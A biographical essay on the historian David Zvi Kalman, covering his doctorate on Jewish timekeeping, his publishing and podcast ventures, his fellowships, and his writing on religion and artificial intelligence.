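# David Zvi Kalman: career and path to writing about artificial intelligence

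## Education and the doctorate on Jewish timekeeping

David Zvi Kalman, who also publishes as DZ Kalman, is a historian of Judaism and technology. He is a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research and education centre in Jerusalem with a North American branch, and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast carried by the legal site Lawfare, Kalman (2026) discussed what religious traditions can teach the people who govern artificial intelligence.

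Kalman trained in the history of sundials, clocks and hours. Like his work on AI, this subject concerns how Judaism responds to new technology. In *Staying Human in the Age of AI*, Kurtzer's (2025) interview with him for the Hartman Institute, Kalman said that Judaism has a long but "understudied" record of confronting new technologies. The Berkman Klein Center's *DZ Kalman* profile describes his doctorate as one of the first sustained studies of the intersection of Jewish history and the history of technology.

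Halakha is Jewish law, built up from the Bible, the Talmud (a compilation of rabbinic debate from late antiquity) and later rabbinic rulings. A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. The Schechter Institutes publish one on Jews in space, which reports a Netanya rabbi's view that an astronaut should count each ninety-minute orbit as a day, and so keep a ninety-minute Sabbath every nine hours. Torah study is the study of Jewish sacred texts, which Judaism treats as a religious act in itself. Much of halakha depends on the time of day, including the rules for when to pray and when the Sabbath starts, so a history of Jewish timekeeping is largely a history of Jewish law.

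### From Islamic law to technology

Kalman took a BA at the University of Toronto, according to the Shalom Hartman Institute's *David Zvi Kalman* profile, and then began a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania. In an interview with Zellis-Paley in *Berakhot No.1*, an episode of a podcast on the Talmud, he said that his first subject was the intersection of medieval Jewish and Islamic law, and that he changed course when he noticed that questions about technology were the ones that excited him. Limmud Toronto's *David Zvi Kalman* (2016), a speaker's note for a Jewish learning festival, still lists Islamic law among his fields, along with Jewish law and the history of technology. By then he was also running a podcast network, Jewish Public Media, and a small publishing house, Print-O-Craft.

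Kalman earned his PhD in Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations with a 382-page dissertation, *Unequal Hours* (2019), which follows one technology from ancient Egypt to the twentieth century. Talya Fishman was his advisor, and Joseph Lowry, David Stern and Adelheid Voskuhl sat on the committee.

He called the result a "proof of concept" for a method. Historians of Judaism and historians of technology had seldom had much contact. In a summary for the *Ancient Jewish Review*, Kalman credits earlier scholars such as Samuel Krauss and Daniel Sperber with identifying the objects named in rabbinic texts, but they were mainly interested in the vocabulary. Studies that followed a technology through time tended to be about something like the printing press, which arrived quickly and whose arrival was obvious to Jewish writers.

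Most technologies before the Industrial Revolution changed too slowly for people to remark on the changes. Jewish authors wrote little about them, and what they wrote is scattered over many centuries. A specialist in the Talmud or medieval commentary will find only a passage or two from that period and see no reason to look further. Kalman instead begins outside the Jewish texts, with the history of the device, and then looks for the points at which Jews must have encountered it. Timekeeping suited this method because its development spans every era and region in which Jews have lived. It was arguably also a favourable case, because halakha depends on the time in a way that it doesn't depend on the plough or the spinning wheel. A proof of concept on timekeeping therefore leaves open how well the method would work for a technology that involves less law.

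### The rabbis' hour

Egyptian evidence for dividing the night into twelve parts dates to at least 2150 BCE, and for sundials and water clocks to about 1500 BCE. The Hebrew Bible contains almost nothing about such timekeeping. The word "hour" appears only in the Aramaic chapters of Daniel, where it means a short while. The first firm evidence of Jews using a formal system comes from the Astronomical Book, preserved within 1 Enoch. The book's Aramaic fragments seem to divide the night into fourteen parts. That scheme was eventually displaced by the twelve-hour day of the Greeks and Romans, which Greek-speaking Jews were the first Jews to use. The rabbis of late antiquity fixed the twelve-hour day permanently in Jewish law.

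Kalman's first substantial argument is that the rabbis adopted the words for hours without the precision. A sundial makes the second hour as easy to find as the third, so people who relied on one could have scheduled things for any of the twelve hours. But when Kalman counted the hours mentioned in rabbinic texts, he found that they cluster on the third or fourth, the sixth and the ninth. Some of the others appear only in a story about God making Adam hour by hour. Kalman concludes that the rabbis expected the public to divide the day no more finely than into quarters, and he points to a Talmudic passage in which God's own daily schedule has four parts. The count alone doesn't prove this, since people with accurate watches still hold meetings on the hour, but it fits his report that ancient synagogues often had sundials as ornament and that serious timekeeping was confined to special settings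 such as astronomy and the courts, which timed speeches.

Midnight is another example. Kalman told Zellis-Paley that the word for it in the Torah is vague. The early rabbis, under Roman influence, used the word for a definite moment, and later rabbis treated that moment as so exact that only God could identify it. Where an older rule required a person to know when midnight or midday was, later texts sometimes replaced the word with "six hours", a looser measure that people could work out.

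The length of an hour also depends on which of two definitions is used. A seasonal hour is one twelfth of the daylight or of the night, so its length changes through the year. An equinoctial hour is one twenty-fourth of a full day and night, the same as the 60-minute hour of a modern clock. In Jerusalem, according to SolarWatch, the longest day lasts 14 hours 13 minutes and the shortest 10 hours 4 minutes, so a daytime seasonal hour lasts about 71 minutes at midsummer and 50 at midwinter.

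Maimonides, the twelfth-century legal authority, held that the rabbis always meant seasonal hours. Kalman disagrees. He finds no evidence that they knew of either definition, and argues that they worked with what he calls a "naïve" hour, assuming that an hour always has the same length and that a day always has twelve hours. Both assumptions can be true only at the equinox. On this reading, the conflict between them explains why the rabbis use "hour" for both a point in the day and a fixed duration, sometimes within a single text, without saying which they mean.

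His best example is a Talmudic passage that describes the day in walking distances. In it, a person walks five mil (a mil is about a kilometre) between dawn and sunrise, fifteen from sunrise to midday, fifteen from midday to sunset and five from sunset to nightfall. These distances stay the same all year, even though the length of daylight changes. If the passage is taken literally, a person in Jerusalem walking thirty mil between sunrise and sunset would take 28 minutes per mil in June and 20 in December.

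A defender of Maimonides could answer that the passage describes an average day, and that people can grasp an idea they have no name for. Kalman concedes that in ordinary cases the texts never specify the type of hour, so either label is a reader's assumption. But the term "seasonal hours" does not appear in Jewish writing until the Islamic period, which supports his reading. He is still inferring from what the texts leave out and from a few awkward passages, but I think his inference is better than the assumption that the rabbis had a clear distinction and never used it.

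### Latitude

The confusion did little harm where the rabbis lived, because every centre of rabbinic learning in late antiquity lay at or below the 34th parallel north, where the length of the day varies only moderately. It varies more in the Rhineland, home to some of the great medieval Jewish academies. Mainz sits at almost 50 degrees north, and *Sunrise and sunset times in Mainz* gives its longest day as 16 hours 26 minutes and its shortest as 8 hours 8 minutes. The seasonal hour there varies by 41 minutes, from 82 to 41, while in Jerusalem it varies by 21.

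One opinion in the Mishnah (the law collection at the core of the Talmud) says the morning Shema prayer must be recited by the end of the third hour of the day. That limit comes 180 minutes after sunrise all year if the hours are fixed, but if they are seasonal, it comes in Jerusalem after 213 minutes at midsummer and 151 at midwinter, so confusing the two causes an error of about half an hour. In Mainz the seasonal figures are 246 and 122 minutes, and the error is about an hour. A worshipper there who waited three sixty-minute hours after sunrise on a December morning would be well into the fifth seasonal hour.

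Rabbis in northern France and Germany were therefore the first to ask how the old rules might need adjusting in summer and winter. The tosafists, the Talmud commentators there, seem to have worked out both kinds of hour for themselves while trying to explain two difficult Talmudic passages. Kalman considers this the most impressive of the northern responses because little theoretical knowledge of timekeeping had survived in Christian Europe for the tosafists to borrow.

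Jews in Islamic lands had learned about astronomical timekeeping by reading. Writers in Judaeo-Arabic took the term "seasonal hours" from astronomers, as Maimonides acknowledged, and Abraham ibn Ezra wrote several works on building astrolabes. But Jewish law hardly changed. Ordinary people could tell the time no better than before, so scholars generally did not demand more of them. The Karaites, Jews who rejected rabbinic authority, did not use hour-based timekeeping at all.

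Muslims had the same problem in the north. In *NASA wants to create a time zone on the moon*, an essay in The Forward, Kalman retells how the medieval traveller Ibn Fadlan met a muezzin in Viking territory who complained that the gap between the last prayer of the night and the first of the morning was too short to boil a kettle. Kalman calls the Jewish version of the problem a "design flaw" that later workarounds, such as starting the Sabbath early in summer, have never fully fixed.

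### The mechanical clock

Mechanical clocks appeared in Europe around 1300 and spread quickly through public squares from the 1370s. The early ones kept poor time, but their striking mechanism changed daily life. It struck once for the first hour, twice for the second, and so on, so anyone within earshot could know the hour. Before that, a bell could mean different things in different towns, and listeners had to guess from the context.

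Jews had no part in building the clocks, but their writings mention clocks by about 1400, within a generation of when they first spread widely. Jewish responses differed by region. In Italy, copyists began to record the hour as well as the date when they finished a manuscript, and book owners wrote down the hours of births and deaths. They all used "Italian hours", a count of twenty-four that starts at sunset, so "22 hours" means two hours before the next sunset. The habit is so regular that Kalman proposes using it as evidence of where a writer came from.

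In Ashkenaz, the Jewish name for the German lands, rabbis asked whether the striking of the town clock should carry legal weight. "Seasonal hours" became a regular term in Jewish texts only in these discussions. Kalman traces its popularity in Hebrew to the 1492 Naples printing of a translation of Maimonides' commentary on the Mishnah. Astronomers had supplied the idea centuries earlier, but it became useful once town clocks struck hours of a different kind. Kalman says it is unclear whether the clock immediately changed practice, though it did make rabbis spell out rules they had been able to leave vague.

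Authorities had long put the time it takes to walk a mil at anything from 18 minutes to half an hour, and most people could not have told the difference. After clocks became more accurate in the seventeenth century and minute hands became standard in the early eighteenth, people could tell the difference, and rabbis had to defend one figure or another.

Zellis-Paley asked whether anything besides technology had driven this move from natural signs to exact times. Kalman said no, and counted newspapers, which let people publish prayer times in advance, as technology. His own history doesn't fully support that answer, because he attributes the appearance of clocks on synagogue exteriors and in Jewish portraits from the eighteenth century to growing Christian toleration, and his last case depends on politics.

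### Protest in Jerusalem, and where the study stops

The dissertation closes with Jewish protests against the timekeeping system adopted in Mandatory Palestine, which Britain ruled after the First World War, and later in the State of Israel. The Ottomans had imported European clocks but set them to twelve at sunset, correcting them slightly each day. The British brought only the European system. Jerusalemites called the new regional time the "Cairo Clock", according to Haredim 10's *For the first time in over 100 years*.

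Turkey soon gave up the sunset system as well, but some haredi (strictly Orthodox) groups in Jerusalem kept it. Kalman described to Zellis-Paley a synagogue with two clocks on its front, one for each system. This is evidently the building in the Jerusalem Foundation's *Tiferet Zion Veyerushalayim Immigrants' Shelter*, whose façade also has a sundial. People once called the sunset system Arab time and now call it the time of the Land of Israel, although Kalman points out that its origins are not Jewish. He had seen it on recent street posters, with ordinary time in brackets for people who planned to attend. He hypothesizes that the groups keep the system as symbolic resistance to the state, but said he did not yet have the full story. Clocks were a political matter for more than one community in the city. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't ask a Jerusalemite what time it is* reported in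 1980 that thousands of ultra-Orthodox Jews and most of the Arabs of east Jerusalem were ignoring Israel's new summer time.

In his summary, Kalman says the main narrative ends "somewhat arbitrarily" at the start of the twentieth century because he was short of time. He hoped to cover the later period in a book. He did not expect it to overturn anything, because he thought the twentieth and twenty-first centuries had made Jewish timekeeping more precise without changing it in kind.

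Kalman makes no claim in the study about computers or AI, and he offers no rule for predicting how Jews will receive an invention. He warns that modern readers, who are used to seeing devices catch on within a few years, wrongly suppose that the sundial changed ancient habits just as fast. Applying lessons from clocks, which took centuries to alter the law, to products that reach millions of people in months needs a separate argument. In 2025 he told Kurtzer that Jews had embraced some technologies and rejected others, and that the record was "all over the place".

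## Publishing, podcasts and the Shalom Hartman Institute

Kalman ran a publishing house and a podcast network while writing his dissertation. Both started small, and the publishing house began with two weddings.

### Print-O-Craft Press

Around February 2014, Kalman began making a bentsher, *Seder Oneg Shabbos*, with two couples who were about to marry. A bentsher is a booklet containing the Grace After Meals, and many Jewish couples give out customised copies at their weddings. They meant to keep selling theirs after the weddings, so Kalman set up Print-O-Craft to handle the money. "I never set out to create a publishing company," he said in a 2015 Ritualwell interview, *Religious Books As Art Objects*. He had put a call for submissions on the website as an afterthought, and people took it seriously. The CJN (2022), a Canadian Jewish magazine, traces the name Print-O-Craft to a business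 his grandfather once owned in Toronto.

Kalman hoped the booklet would have a wider influence. In The Forward's *500 Years Later, a Queer-Inclusive Bentsher*, he argued that ritual books such as the prayer book, the bentsher and the haggadah, the text for the Passover seder, still do much to spread ideology among Jews. He guessed that Orthodox publishers and editors had produced the vast majority of copies in the past thirty years, though he hadn't counted them. If he was right, a more inclusive bentsher could reach people who would never buy a book about inclusion. He also saw a commercial benefit, telling Ritualwell that bentshers and haggadot are the only books Jews regularly use at communal gatherings, so every meal advertises the publisher.

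Sales of the haggadah soon proved him right. Asufa, an Israeli design collective, has produced a new haggadah every year since 2013, giving each of about forty designers a two-page spread. Its members had seen the bentsher and asked Kalman to bring their book to North America. The 2015 edition was entirely in Hebrew, partly because Asufa wanted to measure demand before paying for a translation. Orders came from 42 states and as far away as Japan. After one article about the book, the remaining copies sold out within a couple of hours.

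Print-O-Craft still publishes very little. In *The Jewish Polymath*, a 2019 episode of the podcast Judaism Unbound, Kalman said this was deliberate. He distinguished "perennials", which become relevant again every year with a holiday or season, from books that matter most when they first appear.

In April 2017, Print-O-Craft published *The Illustrated Pirkei Avot* by Jessica Tamar Deutsch. Pirkei Avot is a collection of rabbinic sayings about ethics, part of the Mishnah, that many communities study each year in the weeks after Passover. Deutsch began illustrating it after reading a commentary by the Maharal, a sixteenth-century scholar in Prague, and finished the book as her senior thesis at the Parsons design school. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, it has 128 pages of black-and-white drawings in which whimsical characters act out the rabbis' teachings. Deutsch compared the style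 to that of the underground cartoonist Robert Crumb, but "in PG style". An appendix contains the full Hebrew text. The book sold several thousand copies, which JTA considered good for such a specialised title. A reviewer for the Jewish Book Council thought it came close to its full potential, but wondered whether it gave up some of the depth of older commentaries to reach more readers. Ayin Press now distributes the book, and scheduled shipments to its own and Print-O-Craft's customers for autumn 2026.

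Noam Sienna's scholarly anthology *A Rainbow Thread* (2019) is a 452-page paperback of queer Jewish texts from the first century to 1969, translated from more than a dozen languages. Writing for the Jewish Book Council, the novelist Sacha Lamb counts 120 texts, many of them new to English. They include a love poem by Emma Lazarus to another woman, testimony from a sixteenth-century rabbinic trial in the Ottoman Empire, and a ruling by a nineteenth-century rabbi in Smyrna on a divorce in which the wife had "become male".

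Sienna avoids calling anyone in the texts "gay" or "transgender". Lamb, who knows Sienna, praises this because it lets modern readers find their own connections without forcing modern categories on people of the past. Kalman similarly refuses to credit the ancient rabbis with a later distinction between kinds of hour. The book won 2020 awards from the Association of Jewish Libraries and the Lambda Literary Foundation, according to *Noam Sienna*, a contributor's page at the Yiddish studies journal In geveb. The awards were a considerable success for a press that had started six years earlier with a wedding favour.

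### How the business works

In *I operate a small Judaica business*, an April 2025 article in the Forward, Kalman described the press as a "side hustle" and explained how President Trump's new tariffs might affect it. Most of his books came from Chinese printers. He had once used a printer in Michigan, but it was slow and expensive, and he left after a computer failure there stopped all orders for more than a month.

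His wedding bentshers cost about $3 each, and he expected that to reach $5 or $6. Couples buy them in bulk and want them cheap, so manufacturing makes up a much larger share of the price than it does for an ordinary book. The Asufa Haggadah, which he imports from Israel, faced a 17% tariff. He had kept its price at $36 or less for a decade and thought he would now struggle to keep it under $40.

These were forecasts, and the one for bentshers was close to a worst case. The American Booksellers Association said the law behind the tariffs exempted "informational materials", which would cover most books. Kalman doubted that customs officials would apply the exemption reliably.

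He had a stronger case for new products, most of which are not books. He also sells a twenty-sided version of the dreidel, the four-sided Hanukkah top, which he had risked making because the first production run was cheap enough that a failure wouldn't bankrupt him. By April 2025, the production cost of one project in development had more than doubled, and another's had risen by 26%. A large publisher could spread such a risk over many titles, but Kalman had little capital and expected to become more cautious, though he wrote that importing did not provide most of his income.

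### Jewish Public Media

Unlike Print-O-Craft, which was a business, Jewish Public Media was a non-profit podcast network. Kalman co-founded it in or before 2014. According to the Covenant Foundation's *Jewish Public Media*, the network received a one-year grant of $20,000 in 2014, with Kalman as project director. The grant was for SermonSlam, a kind of poetry slam for sermons, stories and short plays, which the network hoped to expand to dozens of cities. Limmud Toronto listed Kalman as the network's director in March 2016, and Limmud NY (2018) listed him as its executive director.

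Its podcasts covered subjects that synagogues tended to handle awkwardly or not at all. Isaacs (2016), in *People of the Podcast*, recommended two of them among eleven Jewish shows. On *The Joy of Text*, Rabbi Dov Linzer and the sex therapist Bat Sheva Marcus discussed Orthodox Judaism and sexuality. On *Responsa Radio*, Rabbis Avi Killip and Ethan Tucker answered listeners' questions about Jewish law, such as whether a person may use a coffee maker with a timer on the Sabbath. A third show, Jewish Public Media's *Talking in Shul*, was a monthly roundtable hosted by Tamar Fox. It ran for about a decade, and in spring 2025 the hosts announced that they would stop at a hundred episodes (Pod Engine, *Jewish Public Media (All Feeds)*).

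By 2018 Kalman had also become a critic of Jewish podcasting. In *Why Are So Many Jewish Podcasts So Bad*, published in The Forward, he blamed the format's low cost. Rabbis could put recorded lectures online for almost nothing, so lectures filled the religious charts. Schools and institutes then made similar shows for alumni and others who were already interested. The audiences stayed too small for advertisers, so these shows always needed donors, who rarely paid for more than "a series of edited conversation". Kalman thought the best religious podcasts started discussions that could not happen elsewhere, and gave *The Joy of Text* as an example from his own network. He also wanted more storytelling and emotion.

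Much of this argument relies on download charts, which are a poor measure of what a podcast does for its listeners. Mark Oppenheimer, a host of the successful Jewish podcast *Unorthodox*, told The Times of Israel's *The Podcast* in 2018 that he had received almost no mail as a New York Times columnist, but his podcast's listeners wrote in, came to live shows and stopped the hosts on the subway. Kalman partly allowed for this by praising small shows whose makers had never wanted a mass audience. Oppenheimer agreed with him about money, saying that most foundation officers were "clueless" about how engaged podcast listeners are.

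### From fellow to research fellow at Hartman

The Shalom Hartman Institute, whose president is Yehuda Kurtzer, combines a think tank with teaching for rabbis, educators and community leaders. Much of its research takes place in the Robert and Arlene Kogod Research Center for Contemporary Jewish Thought. The Institute's *17 Leading Thinkers Named to Inaugural Hartman North American Scholars Circle* lists the founding members of one of the center's divisions, including professors from Princeton, Columbia and Stanford, a congregational rabbi and a high school teacher. The Institute wants academic work to reach the wider Jewish community. This suited Kalman, who described to Judaism Unbound a "public-first policy" of releasing new research to general readers before publishing it in academic form.

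Kalman joined the Shalom Hartman Institute while still a doctoral student. In 2017, according to the Institute's *David Hartman Center North American Fellows*, it made a fellowship it already ran in Israel available to North Americans. Young scholars in the programme were to apply their research to large questions in Jewish life. The Jim Joseph Foundation's *David Hartman Center Fellows Program of Shalom Hartman Institute of North America* (2018) gives the size of the first cohort as seven, and the Institute's *SHI North America Receives New Jim Joseph Foundation Grant* names Kalman as a member. The foundation funded the programme as part of a $23.7 million investment in Jewish educational leadership across eleven organisations. It had also given a grant to Oppenheimer's podcast.

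By March 2020 Kalman had finished his PhD and become a fellow in residence. Limmud Michigan's programme entry *What is Shabbat in the 21st century?* (2020) gives him that title and describes a session on how technology has changed the Sabbath and what it might become in the next hundred years.

He later became scholar in residence and director of new media. ReligionLink, a directory of sources for journalists, still gives both titles in an undated entry, and The Forward still called him scholar in residence after his tariffs article appeared in April 2025. The Shalom Hartman Institute, however, lists his current post as research fellow in the Kogod center, and Kurtzer introduced him as a research fellow in October 2025. His title therefore changed some time between March 2020 and October 2025.

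At the Institute, Kalman was the founding producer of *Identity/Crisis*, a podcast on which Kurtzer interviews guests about issues facing Jewish communities. Kurtzer credits him with encouraging the Institute to take up podcasting. The show resembles the kind Kalman had criticised in The Forward, an edited conversation that an educational institution produces and invites listeners to sponsor. However, it takes its subjects from the news, which a recorded lecture can seldom do.

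As a researcher, he led the Kogod center's seminar on Judaism and the natural world. In a June 2022 piece, he argued that Jewish thinking about climate change was still focused on prevention even though the damage had already begun. The Institute also lists several of his pieces from April 2023 on kosher food and ritual objects. In one, he asks whether a family's kiddush cup, used for blessing wine, means any less if non-Jews made it. The question was a practical one for Kalman, who was importing dreidels from China. He now leads the Institute's research group on Judaism and artificial intelligence, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

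### Sinai and Synapses, *Belief in the Future* and Harvard

Alongside the fellowship, Kalman helps Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with religion and science, develop ways of teaching Jews about new technology. The organisation lists him as its Senior Technology Advisor. He has also done research or consulting for the Sapir Institute.

Sinai and Synapses produces Kalman's podcast about religion and technology, *Belief in the Future* (2024), with support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It is affiliated with the Faith Family Technology Network. He launched the podcast in 2024, then paused it for almost a year before announcing a second season in June 2026, according to the foundation's *Belief in the Future Podcast with DZ Kalman on Religion & Tech* (2026).

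The break was long for a programme about AI, and Kalman said when introducing the new season that the show's mission had changed. In one of its first episodes, he and Brian Green, a Catholic, read *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's document on AI, issued on 25 May. In another, he interviewed Gerrit Gong, one of the twelve apostles who help lead the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, about a response to AI that puts more emphasis on practice. Kalman had complained in The Forward that Jewish podcasts mostly confined themselves to a Jewish audience, and both episodes took him well outside it.

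Kalman is a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society. According to the Center's undated profile, he is working to build an academic field called Jewish technoculture, the study of how Judaism and technology shape each other. He has taught for Gratz College and the Academy for Jewish Religion, though the Center lists no professorship for him. He also belongs to AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI, and advises Shefa, a Jewish organisation concerned with psychedelics, on scholarly projects.

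## How Kalman came to write about AI

Kalman was trying out AI by 2016, three years before he finished his dissertation on timekeeping. He fed a translation of the Hebrew Bible into a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and had it write more in the same style. The resulting verses often mentioned begetting and the children of Israel, but they made no sense. "The exercise was fun, but it didn't really mean anything," he recalled in *Bible by Bot* (2023), a Shalom Hartman Institute podcast episode.

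He had also learned from podcasting how often technology comes up in Jewish law. In February 2022 he told Geoff Mitelman of Sinai and Synapses that he had once charted the topics of the first fifty or so episodes of *Responsa Radio*, and that about half concerned technology. He had begun to write about algorithms too. His article for The Forward, *What Hasidim can teach everyone about staying safe on the Internet*, opens with a young man whom YouTube's recommendations had drawn towards the alt-right.

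AI and Faith's *David Zvi Kalman, Ph.D* lists January 2020 as the date he joined the group. This is plausible, but nothing else confirms it. The biography beside the date is several years newer, since it mentions a podcast that began in 2024. If the date is right, Kalman joined about a year and a half before the article that made his interest in AI public.

### The Kotzker Rebbe and the CEO of Apple

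That article was *Computers can write Torah now*, published in The Forward in 2021. Kalman had access to GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI had so far opened only to a small group of testers. He typed a sentence in which the chief executive of Apple asks the Kotzker Rebbe, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master, why he should go on believing in God. In GPT-3's continuation, the rabbi compares himself to a lamp that lights the way for others but depends on the sun, and Steve Jobs becomes more observant.

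Kalman also tried other genres with GPT-3. It had Harry Potter recite kaddish, the mourner's prayer, for his godfather. It wrote a poem about *Star Trek* in the manner of the Israeli poet Yehuda Amichai, which was coherent until a father and son had a "conjugal dispute". In two other texts, the ancient rabbis endorsed the equality of women, and one of them, Shammai, defended a border wall by citing a verse about loving the stranger. Kalman ran the program about a dozen times for each of these two, because it often made up biblical verses as evidence. He was therefore showing GPT-3 at its best, and he acknowledged this by calling the results "semi-driverless Torah", which works if a human knows when to brake.

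He worried about what this would do to the authority of Jewish texts. He argued that people who study them seldom check where a passage comes from, because forgeries are rare and writing a convincing responsum takes years of learning. Once a machine can imitate the style, the style is no longer evidence of that learning. Accepting machine-made texts would devalue the style, but rejecting them wouldn't restore its value, because readers would still need another way to tell which texts were genuine.

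Kalman's solution was to treat GPT-3's output as human work in a new arrangement, since the model had learned from a huge number of web pages, all written by people. He was already using it this way in class, giving students its answer to the question of what Judaism can add to technological ethics as a sample of what everyone already thinks, then pushing them to say more. He concluded that both the threats and the rewards were real, and that for rethinking Torah "there could be no better partner than a machine".

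This addresses the complaint that the texts are alien, but not a harder one that Kalman had raised himself. He valued *Dirshuni*, a collection of feminist midrash (creative interpretation of the Bible in the rabbis' style), because its writers meant what they wrote and thought the work sacred. But a text made by rearranging other people's sentences has no author who means it. He also correctly predicted that congregations would soon hear computer-assisted sermons, and by 2025 he was telling rabbis not to let AI write their sermons.

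### From curiosity to public issue

In July 2022 Kalman wrote about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In his Slate article *What We Can All Learn From How Jewish Law Defines Personhood*, Kalman assumed Lemoine was wrong, but objected that journalists were treating the question as unprecedented when religions had discussed nonhuman minds for centuries. He was also dismissive of religions built around AI, such as the engineer Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI, which had closed after several inactive years, and he compared robot priests to Tickle Me Elmo dolls.

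After this essay he wrote less about AI's effect on texts and more about its effect on the idea of a human being. The Shalom Hartman Institute lists another of his essays, from 31 March 2023, on the soul-searching about human nature that AI had prompted. He returned to the subject in 2024 with an essay on the image of God, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

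He also started a free newsletter, *Jello Menorah*, in about 2022. Reletter's directory entry for it, from spring 2026, lists 84 issues, or roughly one every two and a half weeks. The newsletter's motto describes it as a home for "Jewish futurists". Recent issues cover AI avatars of Jewish thinkers, the best possible outcome of AI-assisted Torah study, and his attempts to build a digital dreidel.

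In 2025, J., the Jewish News of Northern California, called Kalman "a lonely voice" on AI in the years before ChatGPT and described the newsletter as one of the only places to follow Jewish news on the subject. The phrase is fair if it refers to his urging Jewish leaders to take AI seriously, but he was not alone in writing about it. He says that Jews had been writing about AI since the 1960s, but that each new author started from scratch because hardly anyone remembered the earlier work.

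The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Kalman a larger audience. He had already been slipping texts written by GPT-3 into his classes to let people feel what it might be like when humans were no longer the only source of religious language. Most Jewish leaders had regarded such things as curiosities. He thought they began to take notice because many of them were teachers, or knew teachers, and ChatGPT could do students' homework.

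In January 2023, on *Bible by Bot*, Kalman discussed the new chatbot with Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. He brought up Chaim ben Betzalel, a sixteenth-century rabbi who opposed the printing press. Chaim told of a poor man wearing borrowed clothes, and of a second poor man who takes him for rich and asks to borrow from him. Chaim compared the second man to someone who learns from a book, since the wisdom in the book is itself borrowed from people. Wolkenfeld sympathized with the man in the borrowed clothes. She thought it empowering for him to be treated as someone with something to give, and said Jewish education depends on people who know a little teaching others.

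Kalman liked the parable but pointed out that Chaim "totally lost". He still resisted the conclusion that people could only adapt. He said that describing AI as something humanity was doing hid the fact that particular companies were making it for profit. He asked Wolkenfeld whether Jewish schools should teach some resistance to such technologies. She said they should, as long as teachers also discussed the reasons with students.

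### The argument about speed

Later that year Kalman gave a fuller answer in *Judaism at the Speed of Technological Change*, an essay for Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas. The issue, *Technology* (2023), was almost ready when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and the publisher, Mark Charendoff, wrote in his note to the issue that he had considered shelving it. Two years later, Kalman told Kurtzer that the war and antisemitism had preoccupied Jewish thinkers, and that the Jewish response to AI had fallen behind those of Mormons, Muslims, Protestants and Catholics.

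Kalman argues that old religions such as Judaism took shape in a world that changed slowly, where rules could stay much the same for centuries. Technology companies now release products constantly, without clear rules for their use, and the public works out its own habits. By the time religious institutions consider how a product should be used, so many people are using it that advice has little effect. He concludes that ethicists have to work at least as fast as the companies.

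He thinks this is possible because people imagine most technologies decades before anyone can build them. He had already made the point to Mitelman, who held that technology outpaces ethics almost by definition. Kalman's counterexample was human gene editing. Polls found people more willing to accept edits that cure a disease than edits that make a child taller or cleverer, although neither was widely available. He said there is a short period when people have instincts about a technology but no settled rules, and that religious leaders can influence them during that period.

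Kalman also wants religious leaders to copy how companies release flawed products and then improve them. They could issue rulings on AI early, even with mistakes, and change them as people respond. In *Sapir* he proposed a think tank that would bring scholars and Jewish communal leaders together with journalists, technology workers and venture capitalists. It would write ethical frameworks for inventions that might never reach the market, and he accepted that some of this work would be wasted. He wrote that Judaism would become "morally obsolete" if it didn't speed up.

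But in the same essay, Kalman writes that public morality cannot be sped up, because it grows out of countless conversations and local experiments. He thinks a hundred teachers trying out classroom rules for several years will achieve more than a thousand opinion pieces. This is compatible with the plan if the think tank's job is to get those experiments started sooner. Even then, the experiments would take years, and a company can replace its product several times while the teachers are finding out what works.

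He supports the argument with cases from the history of technology:

| Technology | How rabbis responded, according to Kalman |
|---|---|
| Printing press | Adopted it within a few decades, because it affected how they taught and held power |
| Firearms | Said little for centuries, though Jews were making and selling guns by the 1420s |
| Zeppelin | One of the first to mention it asked only whether a sukkah, the hut for the festival of Sukkot, could stand beneath one |
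| Radio | Discussed whether a cantor could lead a congregation over the air |
| Electricity | A rabbi in Cairo ruled on its use on the Sabbath and holidays, but complained that he had no time for such questions |

The Cairo ruling is one of Kalman's favourite responsa. In it, the rabbi told his questioner that he had a job and that these were hard questions. Kalman sees the same problem today, since thinking about AI is not among most Jewish educators' main duties. Wolkenfeld made a similar complaint in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), saying it was unclear "whose job it is to think about this".

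These cases are better evidence of narrow attention than of slowness. Rabbis responded quickly to printing, which affected their own work, but didn't take up guns because they didn't see war as their concern. When they did discuss firearms, some of their first questions were about liability for accidental shootings. If they had moved faster but kept the same interests, they would only have reached the question about the sukkah sooner. Kalman partly recognises this, since he also asks Jewish leaders to treat global problems as their own.

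None of the cases shows an early religious response changing the course of a technology. Kalman cites Abraham Joshua Heschel's civil rights work, labour organisers and immigration policy as proof that Jews can have influence out of proportion to their numbers. But these were long campaigns against existing wrongs, and the people who ran them did not have to act early. The case of Chaim ben Betzalel is at least consistent with Kalman's theory, because he attacked the printing press after rabbis had been using it for generations, when Kalman would expect an objection to fail.

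### Kurtzer's objection

Kurtzer doubted that speed would be enough. He said ethicists had debated the atomic bomb during its development, but the people who decided to build and use it had other motives. Most of the ethicists he knew at social media companies were gone. He asked whether anything could restrain a technology "when you're competing basically against capitalism and the market".

"Not really," Kalman answered. He didn't think people could do much about a product, including AI, once it was on sale. He thought the conversation about AI was worth having, but that its potential to change things was "relatively limited". He saw a better chance of influencing technologies that had not yet reached most people, such as the genetic editing of children and glasses with built-in screens. He also said that people could get involved early without working inside the companies.

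This is a large concession from someone who had spent years asking Jews to pay attention to AI, and it doesn't fully answer Kurtzer, whose example was the bomb before anyone had built it. If ethicists lost that argument in advance, arriving early with gene editing may not help either. Kalman's argument also assumes that foresight is easier than it is. In the same interview he said that in three years AI might be much the same, or everyone on earth might be dead. A think tank can prepare for one imagined technology, but it can't prepare in much detail for such a wide range of outcomes.

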